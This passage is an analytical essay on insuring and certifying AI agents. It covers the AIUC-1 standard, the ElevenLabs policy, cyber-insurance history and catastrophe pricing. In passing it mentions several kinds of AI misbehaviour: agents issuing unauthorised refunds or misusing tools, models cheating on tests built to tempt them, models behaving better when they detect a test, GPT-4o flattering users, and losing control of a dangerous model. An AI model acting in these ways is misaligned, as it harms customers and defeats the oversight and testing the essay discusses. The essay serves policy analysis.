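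AIUC published the July 2026 version of the standard with its *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That version of the standard has 51 requirements in force across six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to hijack the agent with malicious instructions |
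| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use for cyberattacks or weapons |

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The July release added two requirements for coding agents. The first requires vendors to protect passwords and other credentials, for example by keeping them out of the code the agent writes. The second requires vendors to guard against common security holes in that code. A vendor might check that every software package the agent suggests exists, since attackers can publish malicious packages under names that models tend to invent.

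In its filing, AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. Under requirement D003, the vendor must prevent the agent from using its tools beyond their intended scope. It could do this by approving a fixed list of payment tools, capping the size of refunds, and recording every use of a tool. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional. An outside auditor then checks the evidence. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says this includes production code, configuration and logs. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and the British standards body BSI also offers the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

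Under requirement D004, outside experts must also test the agent at least every three months. They try to make it take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data. The vendor then fixes the problems they find and has the agent retested. AIUC runs the recurring technical tests itself, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate.

Trout and colleagues note that AIUC-1 sets minimum scores for agents, whereas the international standard ISO 42001 requires testing but sets no minimum. This is an advantage because a vendor can't pass just by writing a policy about testing. But the requirements that AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board include no minimum scores, so a reader can't tell how many wrongful refunds an agent could issue and still pass.

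### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs (2026), a company that makes AI voices, announced the first policy linked to AIUC-1 on February 11, 2026. The policy covers the company's voice agents, which businesses use for customer support, sales and scheduling. The agents first went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, lists the insured perils as financial loss from hallucinations and data leakage.

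ElevenLabs didn't announce the policy's limit, premium or insurer. It also didn't disclose how many of the tests its agents failed, so it is hard to judge how much risk the insurer took on or how safe the agents are.

There seems to be no published evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones, which isn't surprising so soon after the first policy. Even when claims data arrives, a simple comparison could mislead, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification. A better test would follow the same companies before and after certification, or compare certified and uncertified vendors whose agents do similar work and had similar records beforehand.

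### What the standard requires of frontier developers

Very little of this affects how frontier models are trained. AIUC-1 certifies agents that companies have already deployed, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it has no controls for the suppliers of the underlying models. The closest it comes is two requirements in its society domain, on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. A vendor that builds on Claude could presumably submit results that Anthropic has already published, and Anthropic wouldn't have to do anything new.

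Vendors must also investigate their model suppliers, but mainly for data handling, security and compliance. The standard does not specify when a developer should pause training or which dangerous abilities should keep a model from release. If Anthropic or OpenAI sought certification for its own agent, the audit would cover the agent's safeguards but not the decision to build the underlying model.

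The insurance may have the same gap. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations and outages, because those losses would be correlated. This is prudent, but it could remove much of the value of a policy against hallucination. They acknowledge that without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the vendor's own setup caused an error. ElevenLabs did not say in its announcement whether its policy excludes failures of the underlying model.

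Trout acknowledges in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers have much less potential to reduce harm from small risks and from accidents that hurt a product's own customers. A vendor whose agent misquotes prices will lose customers with or without insurance, so it already has a reason to fix the problem. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, the harms that AIUC-1 covers least.

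Trout and colleagues think today's small policies may be more useful for what insurers learn from them than for the cover they provide. That seems right for policies covering refunds and leaked data, but an insurer could handle thousands of refund claims without learning much about whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### Conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Vendors also choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor decides what counts as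 one and which agent to certify. A certificate might therefore not cover the version that a customer uses.

The founders answer that selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, since it would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. This is a good answer if AIUC bears a substantial share of each claim. If its partner insurers pay nearly everything while AIUC collects fees, bad certificates would hurt it mainly by damaging its reputation and driving those insurers away. How they divide the losses doesn't seem to be public. Fees also arrive immediately, while liability claims can take years, so a startup under pressure to grow could be lenient for some time before it suffered any losses.

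Underwriters Laboratories had less of a conflict of interest, because it tested products but didn't sell the insurance. AIUC could move closer to that model by letting an insurer with no stake in its business commission the tests. To its credit, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and recommended that banks be free to use other companies' frameworks. It also warned that relying on a few certifiers could create "correlated false confidence", a risk that applies equally to AIUC.

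### Private standards and government regulation

If private certification works well, governments may feel less need to build their own expertise. Trout attributes this concern to Anton Leicht, who wrote *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* for *The Dispatch* in July 2025, and calls it "very warranted". Trout replies that private and public regulation can strengthen each other. Companies take private rules more seriously when they expect the government to step in if those rules fail, and private and public regulators can pool data on incidents. Insurers also sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby the government to require it, as they did with airbags.

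The airbag example supports Trout's point, but it also depended on a government that could judge the evidence and write a rule. If officials leave AI testing to private firms and never learn to do it themselves, they can't credibly threaten to step in. Leicht's concern is therefore strongest for frontier models, where governments would need the most technical skill.

Some proposals would give private certifiers even more power. Governments would license them to audit AI products, and a company whose product passed would start any negligence case with a presumption in its favour. Trout and colleagues warn that writing a poor standard into law could lock in "compliance theater". Doing so could also weaken the threat of liability that is supposed to make insurers care about safety.

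Frontier developers could also hire outside auditors to examine the company itself, which AIUC-1 does not do. But Zeltser's concern about repeat business would still apply if a developer chose its own auditor, and an auditor doesn't normally pay when a client causes a disaster, whereas an insurer would pay up to the policy's limit. The insurer could refuse to cover a developer until it had read the auditor's full report, so a bad audit would have consequences even if the government did nothing, though only for a developer that wanted cover.

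## The case that insurers cannot price or reduce the risk

Insurers have had leverage over companies' computer security for about twenty years and, by some accounts, have made little use of it. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurance law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff expect the same of AI insurers. They think insurers could charge enough to stay solvent without giving AI companies much reason to be careful.

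### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 Californian law that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. The victims sued, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable in Washington on how to make the market grow faster, because officials hoped insurers would act as regulators. Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. They could also update their requirements every year, while a government might take years to pass a rule.

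The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers never worked out which defences to reward. Companies had to report thefts of personal data, but they could keep most other attacks quiet, and they usually did so to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Records of past attacks were also a poor guide to future ones because attackers changed their methods whenever defences improved. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge of claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They had not expected the surge, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

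Insurers also rarely inspected their customers' systems, and sent out long questionnaires instead. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Better checks would have needed engineers that insurers didn't employ, and customers and brokers disliked intrusive checks. An insurer that insisted on them risked losing business to a competitor with a shorter form. So most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and a company that spent heavily on security often paid about the same as one that didn't.

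Insurers also didn't know which defences to demand, partly because the lawyers they pay to oversee the investigation after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. The victims could use that record in court. Trout (2026) acknowledges in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that in some cases the lawyers have even stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was hacked. This makes the company less likely to lose a lawsuit but leaves it more likely to be hacked again.

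Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, paying for good lawyers and demanding safeguards that look impressive in court. AI incidents are often easy to hide, and a victim of malicious software may never find out that a criminal used a model to write it. Experts agree on little beyond the general value of audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are public and could become frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models.

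Their account of cyber insurance may be too pessimistic about recent years. Trout replies that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making that safeguard standard. Premiums also partly reflect security, since Trout and colleagues report that some insurers give discounts of up to 25% when it is excellent. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy, though careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance, which could explain the gap.

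But Trout and colleagues themselves think insurers could have blunted the ransomware surge by insisting on multi-factor authentication much earlier, and they blame the delay on competition for customers. Insurers seem able to spread a safeguard once everybody agrees that it works, though some years late. There is no such agreement yet on safeguards for frontier AI. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify what customers said about their defences.

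*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same history. It predicts that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because cyber insurance also began with very small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. Trout and colleagues give about $16 billion for the whole world, so at least one of these figures needs a caveat. This growth suggests that insurers will find a way to sell AI policies, but it is weak evidence that the policies will prevent harm.

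Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and test their systems. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the roundtable, and Schwarcz and Wolff don't want to spend another decade waiting for insurers to collect the data. They therefore approve of California's SB 53, even though it limits the penalty to $1 million for an incident that kills more than 50 people. They admit that regulators know no better than insurers which safeguards to require. But a regulator can compel every company to report, and it doesn't risk losing customers by asking for information they would rather not give. Trout also wants reporting rules, so the dispute is mostly about whether insurers could make good use of the data.

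### Test scores in place of claims

Trout calls it "trivially true" that data on AI losses is scarce, since every new risk starts without a claims history. But testers can run an AI agent through a thousand tasks quite cheaply to see how often it fails, and they can't test a nuclear reactor for meltdowns this way. Insurers also already know the cost of many losses that AI can cause, such as those from copyright suits and data breaches.

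Trout and colleagues turn this into a pricing formula. An insurer multiplies the average cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. It adjusts the result for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and the risk of correlated losses, and divides by one minus its profit margin. The insurer estimates the probability from ordinary performance tests and gets an idea of the worst case from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

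Suppose an AI agent handles 500,000 refund requests a year, and in tests it wrongly pays one in 1,000, at an average of $80. The expected loss is 500 × $80, or $40,000. If the adjustments add 50% and the insurer wants to keep 20% of the premium as margin, the premium is $60,000 ÷ 0.8, or $75,000. This seems a reasonable way to price refund errors, because the test closely resembles the job and the cost of a mistake is obvious.

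A general tendency to misbehave is much harder to price. Testers might give two AI models tasks designed to tempt them into cheating, and find that one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 60%. An insurer should want to know this. But if it treated the scores as probabilities of loss, it would charge 60 times as much to cover the second model, which the scores don't justify.

Tasks designed to expose cheating aren't a random sample of what a bank or a hospital asks an agent to do, and a business may have safeguards that catch the cheating before it does any damage. The scores also don't measure losses in dollars. A faked test result counts as one cheating run whether it happens in a hobby project, where it costs nothing, or in a drug trial, where it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers could also train their models to do well on whichever test determines the premium, or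 a model could behave better because it detected the test.

An insurer could learn how well a score predicts losses by selling policies for a few years and comparing customers' scores with their claims, but AI changes too much in that time. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, and a customer who keeps upgrading will end the year with a very different agent from the one the insurer tested.

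An insurer who relied on past claims might overestimate how often AI claims arise and badly underestimate the largest ones. Trout's employer, AIUC, compared public records of AI incidents with measures of use and estimated that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. But the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions.

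One proposed answer is to test more often, as the AIUC-1 standard requires every quarter. This keeps the scores current, but insurers still can't use them to estimate losses in money, because the claims they would need for that arrive after the model has changed.

### One fault, many policies

Most businesses that use AI agents rely on a few suppliers. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The figure comes from a venture capital firm's 2025 estimate of what businesses spend on access to models, so it measures market share, not the share of deployments, and may be out of date. An insurer's own customers could be more or less concentrated.

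Suppose one of the three updates its model, and the new version misreads a common clause in loan contracts. Every law firm and mortgage broker whose software calls that model gets the error on the same day. Their clients lose money and sue, and the claims reach professional indemnity policies at dozens of insurers, as in the example of 100 policies that depend on one model. Insurers normally protect themselves by selling to customers in different regions and industries, so that one hurricane can't hit them all, but that wouldn't help here because the customers all use the same model.

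Something like this has happened on a small scale. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, found that it had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions, and withdrew the change about a week later. The fault reached everyone who used the model, but it didn't produce a wave of insurance claims.

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a fault might not spread so far. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups protect well against an outage but are less useful when a model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

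Each syndicate at Lloyd's sees only its own policies, so none knows how much the whole market would lose if one model failed. Trout and colleagues want the Council of Lloyd's, the market's governing body, to track exposure to frontier AI across all syndicates. Insurers would record which model providers, cloud companies and software tools their customers depend on. The Council could then commission disaster scenarios with estimated losses, as Lloyd's has already done with Cambridge researchers for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues also suggest that the Council set a date by which syndicates must stop covering AI silently, under policies that don't mention it. Without that deadline, the count would miss most of the exposure, since more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still silent in March 2026.

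This would help Lloyd's avoid being ruined by a single fault. But it would show only how much the market could lose, and the Council would still have to guess how likely the loss was. It also wouldn't make the model safer, because the mortgage broker can't fix a fault inside the model, and the broker's insurer has no contract with the developer, who can.

### Deductibles, conditions and other tools

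An insurer that covers the developer directly has more influence, if it can limit moral hazard. The simplest method is a deductible, which makes the policyholder pay the first part of any loss. A $1,000 deductible makes a driver more careful, but even a $10 million deductible would give a company with Anthropic's cash very little reason to take more care.

Insurers can also refuse to sell a policy until the customer adopts certain safeguards. This works if insurers know which safeguards to ask for and can check that the customer adopted them. Cyber insurers struggled with this. Monitoring helps insurers check. Some American car insurers offer drivers a possible discount for letting a device record how they drive. Trout cites a study in which the drivers who signed up were already safer than average and then became 30% safer. For AI, Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could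 tell insurers whether a customer has switched off the content filters and how often the model blocks the customer's requests.

Finally, an insurer can refuse to pay if the policyholder broke the terms. This threat will deter policyholders only if they expect an investigation to catch them. With liability insurance, a refusal may also leave victims with nothing if the policyholder can't pay them itself.

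Insurance reduces harm overall only if these tools prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, so Trout looks at where insurers have done well in other industries. They try hardest when they could lose a lot on a few large customers, and they do best when they specialise in one industry or when policyholders own the insurer. Clear, strict liability also helps, because insurers then save more by preventing accidents than by hiring lawyers.

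Pollution insurance provides some of the better evidence. In the studies Trout collects, insurance against frequent, minor pollution had a weak effect at best and sometimes made companies more careless. Insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm, which fits Trout's view that insurers are most useful for catastrophes. However, engineers know how to build a storage tank that doesn't leak, so the insurers in those studies knew what to demand.

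Trout also accepts that insurers struggle with deliberate crime. Insurance can even attract it, since a kidnapper may expect a larger ransom from an insured victim. A terrorist who wants a model's help with a pathogen presumably doesn't care whether the developer is insured, but would, like a hacker, look for ways around any safeguard the insurer required.

Trout thinks premiums could do some good even if insurers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. Economists distinguish how carefully a company does something from how much of it the company does, and premiums could still affect the amount. If an insurer charges by revenue or by the number of queries, a developer can't lower its premium by improving its safety work, but it pays more as it grows. Trout expects this to slow companies that would otherwise release AI faster and more widely than is good for society.

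This is partly correct, but it makes insurance resemble a tax on size. It would discourage useful growth as much as reckless growth, and would discourage either only if premiums were high enough for a frontier developer to notice. Size is also a poor measure of the worst dangers. A developer could train a model capable of designing weapons and lose control of it before releasing it to any customers, without ever having paid a higher premium for it.

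### How well have insurers priced catastrophes?

Trout looked at cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism to see whether insurers can price rare disasters. The main measure is the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40–60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had an unusually bad year.

Cyber insurers passed this test for most of the period. In 2017 the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million in insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet the American industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike software update disabled computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but it didn't raise premiums much. The exception was 2020 and 2021, when losses jumped. Trout attributes the jump to COVID-19, which sent employees home to work on poorly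 protected computers, and considers it a failure to foresee the pandemic rather than to price cyberattacks.

The pandemic can't explain all of the ransomware surge, because Schwarcz and Wolff date it to 2019 as well as 2020. Whatever caused the attacks, insurers had charged too little for them.

Life insurers had long included epidemics in their models and came through the Covid-19 pandemic fairly well. Insurers who covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses because they hadn't imagined months of lockdowns. Many of them thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that they didn't. Courts might also read the AI exclusions that insurers are now writing more narrowly than the insurers intend.

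Nuclear power is Trout's best example. A 1981 analysis of premiums implied that insurers expected one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years, while a 1975 government report had estimated one in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But premiums also include a charge for uncertainty, so insurers may have come close partly by being cautious. The 1981 analysis also came out two years after the Three Mile Island accident, and the insurers' estimate would be much less impressive if they set those premiums after it. Insurers also limited what they could lose. After inflation, the maximum cover that American Nuclear Insurers offers has barely grown since 1957.

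Terrorism is the clearest case of insurers failing to price a risk. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices enormously, and the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

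Trout concludes that insurers price "known unknowns" competently but fail at "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers they never considered. Pandemics offer some support for this, since the life insurers who had thought about them did much better than the property insurers who hadn't. But four cases chosen by an advocate of insurance can't establish a general rule, and it is too easy to sort them into the two categories after seeing how insurers did. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001, and earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without making them change their prices. Calling September 11 an unknown unknown comes close to defining the term as whatever insurers fail at, which would make the conclusion circular.

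Healthy loss ratios are also weak evidence that insurers have priced very rare events correctly. Suppose a catastrophe happens on average once in 200 years, and insurers charge nothing to cover it. They have about a 90% chance (0.995^20) of going 20 years without one, so they would probably look competent for two decades, even though the catastrophe would ruin them when it came.

Insurers don't have to cover a danger just because they recognize it. After September 11, they understood terrorism much better but sold far less cover for it until the government stepped in. Frontier AI companies publicly describe the catastrophes they fear, so by Trout's rule insurers ought to be able to price them, but so far many American insurers have responded to AI with exclusions too.
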